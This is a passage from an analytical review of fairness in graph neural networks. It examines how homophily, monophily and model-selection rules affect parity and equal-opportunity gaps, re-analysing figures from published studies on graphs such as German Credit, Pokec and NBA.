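Averaging can make groups easy to recognise, but a model learns to treat them differently only if the signal helps it predict the training labels. Suppose 62.5% of both groups repay, and savings are unrelated to repayment. With enough training data, the model learns to give savings no weight. Message passing still raises the accuracy of guessing someone's group from 69% to 85%, but the model's decisions don't depend on savings, so the parity gap is zero. With only a few training labels, savings might correlate with repayment by chance, and the model could learn a pattern that doesn't hold outside the training data.

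Now suppose 75% of group A repay and 50% of group B. Savings still do not help to predict who repays within either group, but they help to identify the group, and the group helps to predict repayment. The lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above the overall average of 62.5%. In effect, it approves the people whose savings look more like group A's:

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Parity gap |
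|---|---|---|---|
| Without edges | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| After one round of averaging | 85% | 15% | 71 points |

The true repayment rates differ by only 25 points. Within each group, savings are unrelated to repayment, so reliable applicants are approved at the same rate as everyone else in their group. The equal opportunity gap is therefore as large as the parity gap. Averaging makes it easier for the lender to recognise members of B, but not to predict which of them will repay.

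However, there can still be a gap when both groups repay at the same rate. If savings predicted repayment within each group, the model would use them and might favour A, whose members have more savings.

Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, study an extreme case in which group and label coincide in the training data. Everyone in one group has one label and everyone in the other group has the other, so the model can't tell which of the two it is learning. They then consider two new people with the same true label but different groups. If both have typical neighbourhoods, their formula for the difference in the expected score for the correct label reduces to

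(k/n) × μₛ² / (μₗ² + μₛ²)

where k/n is the share of training examples with that label, μₛ is the strength of the group signal in the features, and μₗ is the strength of the label signal. If half the examples have the label and both signals are equally strong, the difference is 0.25. Without a group signal it is zero.

Neither homophily nor the number of contacts appears in this reduced formula. (The full theorem uses label homophily, which is the same as group homophily when group and label coincide.) Averaging changes the group signal and the label signal by the same factor, and training adjusts the weights to compensate. But the formula describes only average scores. The weights cannot restore the individual variation that averaging removes, and in the lender's example the parity gap widens because this variation is lost.

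A theorem by Zhu and colleagues also shows that a group signal matters only if the classifier uses it. For a two-layer version of their own model, they prove that the parity gap in predicted probabilities is at most

(L/2) × ‖W‖ × (R + C‖Δ‖)

R is the distance between the groups' mean representations, W contains the weights of the final classifier, and L is a constant below 1. The parity gap is zero if all the weights are zero. The theorem only provides an upper limit on the gap, although Zhu and colleagues describe minimising R as equivalent to minimising the gap. The limit also includes Δ, the largest deviation of each feature from its mean, multiplied by a constant C of at least 10, so it can stay high even when the groups have identical mean representations.

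The real social networks Pokec-z and Pokec-n are strongly segregated, with few edges between regions, but the GCNs that Jiang and colleagues trained on them to predict field of work had parity gaps of only 3.3 and 3.5 points.

### Can a graph reveal groups without homophily?

A graph can also reveal people's groups when their direct contacts are evenly mixed. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, studied Facebook friendships at 97 American colleges in 2005. The share of women among women's friends was close to the share of women at the college, and the share of men among men's friends was close to the share of men. Predicting a student's gender from their friends' genders therefore worked poorly, but predicting it from the genders of friends of friends worked considerably better.

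They explain this by what they call monophily, meaning that some people have a strong preference for friends of one gender, whatever their own gender is. Suppose half of all women and half of all men have 80% female friends, and everyone else has 20%. On average, women and men both have 50% female friends, so there is no homophily. But a woman is more likely to be friends with people who mostly befriend women. They make up 80% of her friends, and the share of women among her friends' friends is

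0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

For a man, the corresponding share is 0.32. Friends of friends therefore reveal gender, although direct friends do not.

The supplement to the published version, *Monophily in social networks introduces similarity among friends-of-friends* (Altenburger and Ugander, 2018), gives figures for Amherst College. On average, 55% of the friends of its 1,015 women were women, and 51% of the friends of its 1,017 men were men, so adjusted homophily was only 0.06. Although the monophily index was also only 0.04 for both genders, it means that the underlying share of same-gender friends varied between students with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Among students with 75 friends, the variance in the number of same-gender friends would be about four times what chance alone would produce.

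One of the more successful methods was LINK, which predicts a student's gender from the list of people they are friends with. Altenburger and Ugander use a simplified version to show why it works. If equal numbers of women and men have disclosed their gender, each friend multiplies the odds that the student is a woman by roughly

(F + 1) / (M + 1)

where F and M are the numbers of women and men among that friend's own friends with known gender. A friend with 40 female and 10 male friends multiplies the odds by 41/11, or 3.7. A friend with 25 of each leaves them unchanged. The friend's own gender does not enter the calculation.

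To check that monophily was enough for prediction, Altenburger and Ugander generated artificial networks with monophily but no homophily. A majority vote among direct friends had no predictive power, while LINK and a majority vote among friends of friends both worked well.

A GNN with two rounds of message passing can pick up the same pattern if its input features differ by gender. The invented network with friend shares of 80% and 20% shows this when everyone has ten friends and a feature whose group means are one standard deviation apart. One round multiplies the squared gap between the group means, relative to the variance, by about 0.05, so the gender signal almost disappears. Two rounds multiply it by about 5. The second figure accounts for chance differences in who people's friends are, but assumes that a person's friends don't know each other. The network's sensitive homophily ratio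 is 0.5, exactly its chance baseline.

In school surveys where students could name up to five boys and five girls as friends, direct ties predicted gender better than friends of friends did once Altenburger and Ugander ignored who had named whom. The limit on names restricts homophily and makes students' choices look more balanced than they otherwise might, but it doesn't restrict who names a given student. Some students were popular mostly with girls or mostly with boys, so LINK could still infer gender accurately from whom each student had named.

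## Do models that use the graph treat groups less equally?

A GNN often has a larger parity gap than an MLP trained on the same people, but graphs with higher sensitive homophily ratios do not consistently have larger increases. Among six widely used graphs, German Credit, with a ratio of 0.80, has by far the largest increase. The two Pokec graphs have ratios of 0.95 and increases of only one or two points. Some of the published increases also have causes other than the group structure of the graph.

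In *Towards Fair Graph Representation Learning in Social Networks*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) call sensitive homophily "a fundamental reason" for the unfairness of GNNs. They typically count a graph as highly homophilous if at least half of its edges connect members of the same group. With two groups, random mixing produces at least that share, so their criterion doesn't separate segregated graphs from mixed ones. If their explanation is right, GNNs should have larger gaps between groups than MLPs, and the difference should be greater in more segregated graphs.

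### The comparison on six graphs

Qian and colleagues trained an MLP and a GCN on three similarity graphs (German Credit, Credit Defaulter and Bail) and three graphs of observed connections (Pokec-z, Pokec-n and NBA). They tuned both models, ran each five times from different random starting points, and used the same rule to choose which version to keep.

The rule chooses among the versions of the model produced after each pass through the training data. It keeps those that come close to the best accuracy, AUC and F1 on a separate validation set, then selects the one with the smallest sum of parity gap and equal opportunity gap. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random favourable case higher than a random unfavourable one. F1 combines the share of favourable predictions that are correct with the share of favourable cases that the model identifies. The required level for these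 measures falls in steps from 95% to 90% of the best values, but as printed, the procedure always ends with the fairest version above 90%.

The results below are means and standard deviations over the five runs. Accuracy is in per cent and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Graph | Sensitive ratio | Adjusted homophily | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy | MLP parity gap | GCN parity gap | Added gap |
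|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.80 | 0.52 | 71.4 ± 1.4 | 71.5 ± 1.2 | 7.3 ± 6.4 | 36.7 ± 11.6 | 29.4 |
| Credit Defaulter | 0.96 | 0.56 | 76.9 ± 1.9 | 73.6 ± 0.8 | 2.3 ± 4.5 | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Bail | 0.52 | 0.04 | 88.1 ± 0.6 | 84.5 ± 1.3 | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 7.4 ± 0.9 | 6.7 |
| Pokec-z | 0.95 | 0.89 | 65.2 ± 1.1 | 69.4 ± 0.2 | 2.8 ± 0.7 | 4.8 ± 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Pokec-n | 0.95 | 0.89 | 67.4 ± 0.4 | 70.2 ± 0.5 | 6.6 ± 1.1 | 7.8 ± 0.8 | 1.3 |
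| NBA | 0.72 | 0.29 | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 72.0 ± 0.7 | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 0.9 | −2.0 |

The GCN has the larger parity gap in five of the six graphs. However, the added gap has a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the sensitive ratio and about −0.1 with adjusted homophily. Six graphs are too few to estimate a correlation, but these don't show a strong positive one.

The Bail result is particularly hard to reconcile with the claim. The graph links defendants almost at random with respect to race, so averaging over neighbours should weaken the racial signal, yet the parity gap rises by nearly seven points. In the Pokec graphs, averaging should make region very easy to recognise, but region is a weak predictor of people's field of work, so the model gains little accuracy by using it.

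The results for the six graphs divide more clearly by where the edges came from than by homophily. In the similarity graphs, the GCN's parity gap is 7 to 29 points larger than the MLP's, and its accuracy is equal or lower. In the observed networks, the GCN is 3 to 5 points more accurate than the MLP, and the parity gap changes by 2 points or less. However, the equal opportunity gap rises by about 3 points in all three observed networks.

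The fall in the NBA graph is too small to mean much. If the test set has about 200 players, as in Dai and Wang's split, only about 55 of them come from outside the United States, and one different prediction among those players changes the parity gap by almost 2 points. The standard deviations don't fully reflect this uncertainty, because they measure how results vary with the random starting point, not with the sample of players.

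### When a model gives everyone the same prediction

A model that makes the same prediction for everyone has a parity gap of zero, and the selection rule can pick such a model. In Credit Defaulter, 78% of users don't default, so a model that predicts nobody will default is right 78% of the time, which is enough to pass the rule's accuracy threshold.

The published figures strongly suggest that this happened in four of the MLP's five runs. Its parity gap has a mean of 2.26 points and a standard deviation of 4.51. Five non-negative numbers can have a standard deviation of twice their mean only if four of them are zero, so the fifth run must have had a gap of about 11.3 points. Four runs with an accuracy of 77.9% and one with 73.0% would also give exactly the published mean of 76.9% and standard deviation of 1.9. The F1 scores and equal opportunity gaps follow the same pattern.

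In the one run where the MLP distinguished between users, its parity gap was about the same as the GCN's average of 11.5 points. The added gap of 9.2 points for Credit Defaulter therefore comes from model selection and is not evidence about the graph.

German Credit has a milder version of the problem. Given that 70% of the clients are good risks, the average accuracy and F1 imply that the MLP classified roughly 92% of clients as good risks and the GCN about 72%. Approving everyone would have been 70% accurate, hardly worse than either model. The two models rank clients about equally well, with AUCs of 72% and 74%, so the MLP's smaller gap may be partly because it classifies so few clients as bad risks. A fairer comparison would set the same approval rate for both models.

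Qian and colleagues compared rules for selecting among versions of FairGNN, a GNN designed to be fair. On the NBA graph, selecting for the highest AUC produced a version that put every player in the same salary class, so its parity gap was exactly zero, but its accuracy was 48% and its F1 was zero. The versions selected by the other rules had gaps of 1.4 to 7.0 points.

### How large are the gaps in the labels?

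A parity gap can also grow because a model has become more accurate, if the true outcomes differ between groups. A perfect model's parity gap would equal the difference in true outcomes. In German Credit, that difference is 7.5 points, as 72.3% of men and 64.8% of women are good risks. It is 5.6 points between age groups in Credit Defaulter and 7.5 points between races in Bail.

For an imperfect model, the formula for a group's approval rate provides a useful comparison. If the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives

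parity gap = gap in the labels × (TPR − FPR)

A more accurate model usually has a larger TPR − FPR, so its parity gap grows even if its error rates are the same in both groups. TPR and FPR can be estimated from the label counts and the published accuracy and F1. The table compares the actual gap with the gap that equal error rates would produce. It includes the two Twitter graphs, for which Qian and colleagues ran the same comparison.

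| Graph | Gap in labels | MLP, equal error rates | MLP, actual | GCN, equal error rates | GCN, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 7.5 | 1 | 7.3 | 2 | 36.7 |
| Credit Defaulter | 5.6 | below 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 11.5 |
| Bail | 7.5 | 5 | 0.8 | 5 | 7.4 |
| Sport | 85.5 | 29 | 30.4 | 77 | 81.1 |
| Occupation | 33.5 | 15 | 21.4 | 18 | 25.2 |

The Sport graph has the largest parity gap, but this is weak evidence of unfairness. In the data, 92% of the white athletes and only 7% of the Black athletes play baseball, so any model that predicts an athlete's sport accurately must have a very large parity gap. The MLP uses only the text of five tweets and is right 67% of the time, with a parity gap of 30 points. The GCN also uses whom athletes follow, mostly people in their own sport. It is right 95% of the time, with a parity gap of 81 points.

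Both models would still show nearly all of the gap if their error rates were the same for Black and white athletes. The equal opportunity gap is 9.0 points for the MLP and 3.5 for the GCN, so by that measure the GCN treats the two groups more equally. It is also unclear why either sport should count as the favourable prediction.

In the Occupation graph, using the edges raises accuracy from 79% to 82% and the parity gap from 21.4 to 25.2 points. The parity gap implied by equal error rates rises by about the same amount. The actual gap is nearly 7 points larger than the implied gap with or without the edges, so the excess seems to come from the features, not the edges. The equal opportunity gap, however, rises from 13.1 to 16.0 points.

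In Bail, the GCN's parity gap of 7.4 points is almost the same as the gap in the labels. The MLP's gap of 0.8 is unusual because it is well below the 5 points that equal error rates would produce. The MLP's mistakes must offset the difference in outcomes, a coincidence made more likely by the selection rule, which favors small gaps. The equal opportunity gap is 4.4 points for the MLP and 4.3 for the GCN. The parity gap alone therefore doesn't show that the graph made predictions about defendants less fair.

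On German Credit, by contrast, the GCN's parity gap is almost five times the gap in the labels, and its equal opportunity gap is 29 points, compared with 3 for the MLP. Among clients who are good risks, the GCN is therefore much more likely to classify those of one gender correctly. Of the six graphs, this one offers the strongest support for the claim that a segregated graph leads to unequal treatment, even allowing for the MLP's high approval rate. However, the published gaps are absolute values, so we can't tell from them whether women were the ones disadvantaged.

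### Do other comparisons agree?

Dai and Wang had made the comparison earlier on the three observed networks, and their results helped establish the view that graphs make discrimination worse. They also tested a graph attention network (GAT), which is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and an MLP with extra features that summarise each person's position in the graph.

| Graph | MLP | MLP with graph features | GCN | GAT | Added by the GCN | Added by the GCN in Qian and colleagues |
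|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 3.8 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Pokec-n | 3.3 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| NBA | 6.0 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 10.2 | 1.9 | −2.0 |

All the models that use the graph have larger parity gaps than the plain MLP. The differences are well above the spread across runs on the Pokec graphs, but not for the GCN on the NBA graph. In that case, the equal opportunity gap rises more clearly, from 6.1 to 17.8 points. The MLP with graph features does no message passing, but its gaps are also larger, so information about connections can increase the parity gap even without averaging over neighbours.

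For the same three networks, Qian and colleagues found much smaller increases, and in one case a decrease. They chose models using a rule that favors small gaps, which may explain part of the difference. The number of features also differs between the papers, with 59 for Pokec in one and 69 in the other. A graph's homophily cannot explain why using the graph adds 6 points to the gap in one paper and 2 in another.

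In some networks, using the edges greatly reduces the parity gap. Loveland and Koutra compared each GNN's gap with the MLP's on their own graphs. One of these, Pokec-Fair, contains 69,949 Pokec users. The models predict which of five kinds of job a user has, and gender is the sensitive attribute. With an ordinary random split, the GCN's parity gap was 34 points smaller than the MLP's, and its F1 was slightly higher.

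Averaging over neighbours could well explain this. Users in this graph have fewer than four contacts on average, and in Pokec as a whole only 44.5% of links join people of the same gender. With these figures, the signal factor from the previous section is about 0.07, so one round of averaging removes most of the information about gender. If the MLP relied on gendered features to predict fields such as construction or healthcare, the GCN would have much less of that information.

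Their Facebook graph, which covers students at an American university, fits the pattern less well. The models predict each student's major. Friendships at American colleges are close to evenly mixed by gender, but the GCN's parity gap was 6 points larger than the MLP's. The gap for LINKX, which learns directly from each person's list of contacts, was 10 points larger. This could be because such lists reveal gender even without homophily, as Altenburger and Ugander had found at American colleges.

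Pérez-Peralta and colleagues averaged results over five graphs and found almost the same parity gap for the GCN (8.6 points) and the MLP (8.5 points). They kept the most accurate version with a parity gap below 20 points on the validation data. The GCN's gap may still be larger than the MLP's on some graphs and smaller on others, since the standard deviations are 12.6 and 9.9 points. One of the graphs is a version of German Credit with age as the sensitive attribute. Its sensitive ratio of 0.746 is exactly what random mixing would produce given the sizes of its two age groups.

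A broader benchmark, *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025), tests how far such results depend on researchers' choices. It compares up to 96 combinations of fairness method, type of GNN and rule for ending training on nine graphs, and each of the three choices had a large effect on the results. It includes no MLP, so it cannot measure the effect of using the edges.

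Sasaki also found that higher accuracy often came with larger gaps in three graphs of public figures, built from online knowledge bases. For the one from Wikidata, the labels make this almost unavoidable. Among people with a recorded gender and occupation, 77% of the men and 21% of the women are politicians, so a model that predicts this perfectly has a parity gap of 56 points. (The homophily columns in the benchmark seem to be in the wrong order for Pokec. They give a sensitive ratio of 0.59 and a label ratio of 0.95 for Pokec-n, whereas other papers report the reverse.)

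### What happens when only the edges change?

Comparing a GCN with an MLP shows the effect of giving a model all the edges at once. Because the edges carry information about labels as well as groups, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of sensitive homophily. Comparing graphs with different homophily ratios can't either, because the graphs also differ in their people, features and outcomes. Experiments that control the edges provide better evidence.

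Qian and colleagues generated two artificial graphs of 5,000 people, Syn-1 and Syn-2, setting a separate edge probability for each combination of group and label. The sensitive ratios are 0.68 and 0.72, where chance would give about 0.5. In Syn-1, both groups have favourable outcomes about equally often, and the parity gap is 1.8 points for the MLP and 11.0 for the GCN. In Syn-2, the groups' rates of favourable outcomes differ by 12 points, and the parity gap is 10.5 points for the MLP and 22.0 for the GCN. The GCN is about 8 points more accurate than the MLP on both graphs.

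These increases come from an imbalance in the edges. In Syn-1, the most densely connected people in one group are those with unfavourable outcomes, while in the other group they are those with favourable outcomes. The GCN classifies these two sets of people most accurately, at 95% and 92%, compared with 82% and 76% for the MLP. For people with unfavourable outcomes in the second group, accuracy rises only from 77% to 79%, so that group gets more favourable predictions than it should. If the edge probabilities were the same for both groups, the groups would be interchangeable, and neither would have an advantage on average at any sensitive ratio.

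An artificial test by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues has a single "bias" setting. Their formulas imply that raising it from 0 to 1 increases the sensitive ratio from 0.50 to 0.73. Raising it also takes group and label from unrelated to identical and makes the features depend on the group instead of the label. The test therefore can't show which of these changes makes predictions less equal.

The similarity graphs that Qian and colleagues edited are more informative, because they allow a comparison of GCNs on different graphs of the same people, with the same features and labels:

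| Graph | Sensitive ratio | Label ratio | GCN accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.80 | 0.59 | 71.5 | 36.7 | 28.8 |
| New German | 0.79 | 0.75 | 82.1 | 24.5 | 6.2 |
| Credit Defaulter | 0.96 | 0.74 | 73.6 | 11.5 | 9.6 |
| New Credit | 0.95 | 0.94 | 82.6 | 16.9 | 24.3 |
| Bail | 0.52 | 0.78 | 84.5 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| New Bail | 0.66 | 0.78 | 92.2 | 10.0 | 4.5 |

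In German Credit and Credit Defaulter, the sensitive ratio hardly changes and label homophily increases, but both gaps fall considerably in German Credit and rise considerably in Credit Defaulter. The rise in New Credit probably occurs because every edge the researchers removed joined two older users with different labels. The share of older users' edge ends that lead to someone with the same label rose from 0.74 to 0.95, while for younger users it stayed at about 0.68, so the graph became much more informative about older users than about younger ones.

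Bail comes closest to testing sensitive homophily alone, because the racial ratio rises while the label ratio stays the same and the number of edges grows by only about 1%. The parity gap increases by 2.6 points, and the equal opportunity gap hardly changes. But accuracy also rises by nearly 8 points, partly because the researchers used the true labels to decide where to add edges. With equal error rates, the higher accuracy alone would add about 1.3 points to the parity gap. The remaining 1.3 points are within the variation between runs.

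A control graph would make such a test more convincing. *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (2026) uses one to study label homophily and accuracy. In the treatment graphs, the researchers rewire nodes with unusual local label ratios to move each ratio one neighbour closer to the graph's average. In the control graphs, they rewire edges at random but leave the local ratios unchanged. Every node keeps its degree and features, and the trained models stay the same, so a difference in accuracy between the two sets can be attributed to local label homophily.

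The same design would work with groups in place of labels, as long as the rewiring left everyone's local label ratio unchanged. The researchers would also have to retrain the models on each graph, because testing a model trained on the original edges would not reveal what it would have learned from a more segregated network. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* varies group mixing in artificial graphs of fixed size and density, but its models predict edges, not outcomes for people.

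## Why can minority subgroups fare worse than the average suggests?

Accuracy over a whole graph mostly reflects the majority, so a GNN can score higher than an MLP while doing little for a minority, or even harming it. If members of the minority are mostly connected to each other, averaging over neighbours makes their group easy to recognise, and the model may come to rely on group membership. If they are mostly connected to the majority, averaging dilutes their features with those of the majority. If the minority is small, the model also has few similar examples to learn from. More segregation reduces the dilution but makes the minority easier to recognise, so changing it can help in one respect and hurt in the other.

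*Minorities in networks and algorithms* (Karimi, Oliveira and Strohmaier, 2022) uses "minority" for a group that is smaller than the others. Much of the research on GNNs is instead about people with unusual neighbourhoods, whatever the size of their group. In the lender's graph of 1,000 edges, the smaller group, B, also has unusual neighbourhoods in terms of group membership. The graph's homophily ratio is 0.90, but members of B have only half of their contacts in their own group. Their local label ratios may not be unusual, since members of B could know just as many people with their own repayment record as members of A do.

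### Recognition and dilution in the lender's graph

Suppose the 1,000 edges connect 200 applicants, 160 in group A and 40 in group B. Members of A have an average of 11.25 contacts, 10.6 of them in A, while members of B have an average of 5, 2.5 of them in B. Savings in each group are distributed as in the earlier example.

One round of averaging over neighbours moves A's mean savings from 5 months to 4.90 and B's from 3 to 3.83. The minority has moved about 40% of the way towards the majority, which has hardly moved. Yet the groups are now easier to tell apart, because averaging has removed so much individual variation. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between them has grown from 1 to about 1.5. It would be about 2.8 if no edges ran between the groups.

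Dilution does the most harm when different features matter in different groups. Suppose that payments into an informal savings club predict repayment in B, while in A they vary just as much for unrelated reasons. Length of employment does the same job for A and is uninformative in B. Assume also that 80% of people's contacts within their own group share their repayment outcome. One round of averaging then multiplies the difference between repayers and defaulters, measured in standard deviations, by roughly

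(1 + 0.6 × contacts in own group) / √(1 + all contacts)

The 0.6 is the 80% of contacts who share the outcome minus the 20% who do not. Message passing multiplies the strength of the useful signal by 2.1 for A, the majority, but by only 1.02 for B, the minority. Overall accuracy would still rise considerably, since four in five applicants belong to A. If all five contacts of each member of B were in B, B's factor would be 1.6, still below A's because members of B have fewer contacts.

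Dilution can sometimes help the minority. If the model simply favours people with more savings, members of B benefit from having their savings averaged with those of members of A.

In *Equipping Federated Graph Neural Networks with Structure-Aware Group Fairness*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023) study GNNs that several organisations train together without sharing their data. According to their theorem, the correlation between a model's representations and the sensitive attribute grows with the difference between the shares of within-group and cross-group edges, and is zero when the two shares are equal.

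This is reasonable for two groups of equal size, but not for a small minority. If people average over their contacts only, the gap between the two groups is multiplied by the adjusted homophily, so it disappears under random mixing and not at a ratio of 0.5. For the lender's graph the multiplier is 0.44, while Cui and colleagues use the difference 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. That difference is the same for every graph with a ratio of 0.90, including the one in which no member of B has a contact in B. Their formula also multiplies each group's mean by its size, so it can give a correlation even when the two groups have identical means, which averaging over contacts cannot produce.

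### Neighbourhoods dominated by one group

Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*, measured fairness separately for nodes in different kinds of neighbourhood. They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes and 10,000 edges, varying label homophily and sensitive homophily independently from 0.1 to 0.9. They then binned the nodes by local label ratio and local group ratio and measured the parity and equal opportunity gaps within each bin.

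The study compared two families of GNN. The GCN, the GAT and a simplified GCN blend a node's own features with those of its neighbours. The other family, which includes GraphSAGE and H2GCN, keeps the two apart, so a model can learn that a person differs from their contacts. When assessing a member of B, the lender could use such a model to weight that person's own savings-club payments differently from their contacts' payments, which should limit how much the contacts' payments dilute the person's own.

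The designs that keep the features apart had higher F1 scores and smaller gaps in nearly every kind of neighbourhood. Their advantage was greatest where the local group ratio was at least 0.8 or at most 0.2, meaning that one group made up nearly all of a person's contacts. This fits the averaging calculation for two equal groups, in which the group signal was strong at both extremes and weak in between. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 25%. The results section reports improvements of 18% in the parity gap and 35% in the equal opportunity gap in neighbourhoods where the local label and group ratios diverge, and it isn't clear how these figures relate to the 25%.

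The artificial data may have a weakness. Loveland and colleagues describe features that depend on a node's group but not on its class, and in their balanced graphs group and class were also unrelated. If this description is complete, the features could not predict the class at all, and any parity gap must come from chance patterns in the training labels. These patterns would favour each group equally often, but the gaps are absolute values, so they don't cancel out when averaged over runs. The experiment would then show how strongly each design reacts to a spurious group signal, which is a useful but narrower result.

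They also tested both families on two real graphs. The figures are percentages for accuracy and percentage points for the gaps.

| Graph | GNN design | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | Blends features | 66 ± 2 | 6 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 |
| Pokec-n | Keeps them apart | 69 ± 0 | 1 ± 1 | 2 ± 0 |
| NBA | Blends features | 63 ± 5 | 8 ± 5 | 6 ± 2 |
| NBA | Keeps them apart | 72 ± 2 | 4 ± 3 | 11 ± 4 |

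On Pokec-n, keeping the features apart gives better results on all three measures. On the NBA graph, doing so nearly doubles the equal opportunity gap, although Loveland and colleagues consider that graph too small for firm conclusions. The comparison does not include an MLP, so it cannot show how much of either gap comes from the edges.

These results also aren't about a minority in the sense of a small group. In Pokec-n, 98.5% of users have a local group ratio above 0.6, so a neighbourhood dominated by one region is normal for people from both regions. The difference between the two families begins to appear among users with a local label ratio below 0.4, whose contacts mostly come from their own region but work in other fields.

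### What does the theorem about local homophily predict?

Loveland and Koutra turn to label homophily and ask what happens to people whose local label ratio is unusual for their graph. Their theorem, discussed earlier for people with typical neighbourhoods, covers this case too. Suppose everyone has d contacts and the graph's label ratio is h. For two people from different groups who have the same true label and a local label ratio of h + α, the difference in expected scores for the correct label is

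(k/n) × μₛ² / (μₗ² + μₛ²) × [1 + d(2h + 2α − 1)] / [1 + d(2h − 1)]

The part before the square brackets is the gap for typical neighbourhoods. The rest shows how the gap changes with α, a person's departure from the graph's overall ratio. With ten contacts and an overall ratio of 0.8, it comes to (7 + 20α)/7:

| Local label ratio | α | 7 + 20α | Gap relative to a typical neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
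| 1.00 | +0.20 | 11 | 1.57 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 0.45 | −0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.50 | −3 | −0.43 |
| 0.10 | −0.70 | −7 | −1.00 |
| 0.00 | −0.80 | −9 | −1.29 |

In Loveland and Koutra's formula, the gap already exists at α = 0. It shrinks as the local ratio falls, disappears at 0.45, and then reverses, so that the other group has the advantage. Among people with fewer similar contacts than is typical, only those with a local ratio below 0.1 have a larger gap than people with typical neighbourhoods. The formula therefore doesn't support the paper's summary of the theorem, which says that the gap grows as α moves away from zero and that unequal treatment arises when α is not zero.

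The gap vanishes at 0.45 because a person's own value and those of 4.5 similar contacts cancel the values of 5.5 dissimilar ones. This point depends on the number of contacts but not on the graph's overall homophily ratio.

The steps of the proof in the appendix give a gap twice as large as the printed one, but both vanish at the same point. The proof assumes that contacts with the same label always belong to the same group, so the theorem cannot separate the effects of label homophily and sensitive homophily.

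A gap in scores also need not become a gap in decisions. In the proof, α multiplies the expected scores for both people and both labels by the same factor, so the label with the higher score changes only if that factor turns negative. If the label signal is stronger than the group signal, the average scores favour the correct label for both people when the local ratio is above 0.45, and the wrong label for both when it is below. Unusual neighbourhoods would then cause the same errors in both groups. If the group signal is stronger, the model is right about one person and wrong about the other, and which person it gets right switches at 0.45. Real people vary around these averages, so decisions would be least reliable near 0.45.

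### Unusual neighbourhoods in three datasets

Loveland and Koutra assembled three graphs to test the idea on real data. Two, from Pokec and Facebook, appeared in the comparison of GNNs with MLPs. The third, Tolokers-Fair, contains contributors to a crowdsourcing platform.

| Graph | People | Outcome to predict | Sensitive attribute | Label ratio | Lowest possible chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
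| Tolokers-Fair | 11,758 | Banned or not | English or another language | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| FB-Penn94-Fair | 7,016 | One of five majors | Gender | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Pokec-Fair | 69,949 | One of five kinds of job | Gender | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The paper describes Tolokers-Fair as leaning towards homophily and the other two graphs as heterophilous. But the homophily expected by chance can be much lower with five classes than with two, so those two graphs may well have more label homophily, relative to chance, than Tolokers-Fair.

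For each graph, Loveland and Koutra trained models on a random split and on a split that puts people with common local label ratios mostly in the training set and people with rare ones mostly in the test set. If 60% of people have a high local ratio, 30% a medium one and 10% a low one, the second split, at the setting used in the paper, assigns 99.5% of the high group, 76% of the medium group and 0.4% of the low group to training. The model therefore learns almost nothing about people with low ratios, even though they make up much of the test set.

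On the second split, the parity gap rose by an average of 13.6 percentage points on Pokec-Fair and 8.6 on Tolokers-Fair, and it fell by 3.4 on FB-Penn94-Fair. The gap rose most on the graph whose training and test neighbourhoods differed most, and it fell on the graph where they differed least. Loveland and Koutra call the relationship nearly linear, but it is based on only three graphs, which also differ in many other ways.

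All of these figures are differences from an MLP, including the headline fairness loss of up to 24%, which comes from a version of FairGNN on Pokec-Fair. This model's parity gap was 70 points smaller than the MLP's with the random split and 46 points smaller with the unusual test set, so it lost part of its advantage but was still much closer to parity than the MLP.

The paper doesn't report the MLP's own gaps, but its other results limit what they could be. On the random split, one GNN's gap was 76 points smaller than the MLP's. Since a gap can't be negative, the MLP's must have been at least 76 points. By the same reasoning, it was at least 70 points on the unusual test set. FairGNN's gap was therefore between 6 and 30 points on the random split and between 24 and 54 on the unusual test set, so it probably rose, but by an unknown amount.

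Across the three graphs and seven GNNs, only nine of the 21 combinations had a larger parity gap than the MLP on the unusual test sets, by at most 8 points. Some of the models with smaller gaps predicted too poorly to be useful. On Tolokers-Fair, the two models based on Nifty, another method for fair GNNs, had F1 scores 56 to 63 points below the MLP's. Each result is also an average of just three runs.

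### Rewiring the same graphs

Loveland and Koutra then changed the edges of the three graphs to see whether the overall label ratio matters. They chose a target distribution of local ratios, with a mean of either 0.77 or 0.23, and calculated which nodes had to change and by how much. For example, a person with ten contacts, three of whom have the same label, needs to switch four edges to reach a ratio of 0.7. Adding edges alone would take 14 new contacts, more than doubling the person's degree. The method therefore switches edges first, but only where this moves the nodes at both ends closer to their targets, and adds edges when no useful switches remain.

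In the graphs with high label ratios, the parity gap relative to the MLP was 8.8 points larger on the unusual test set than on the ordinary one, while in the graphs with low label ratios it was 5.4 points smaller. The largest increase, 30 points, was for a Nifty model on the rewired Pokec graph. The paper concludes that people with mostly dissimilar contacts are at particular risk in a homophilous graph.

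The results behind these averages vary a lot. For the plain GCN, the gap rose by 8, 8 and 6 points in the three homophilous graphs. In the heterophilous ones, it rose by 9, fell by 5 and rose by 12. The averages are 7 and 5 points, so the contrast between the two types of graph almost disappears for this model.

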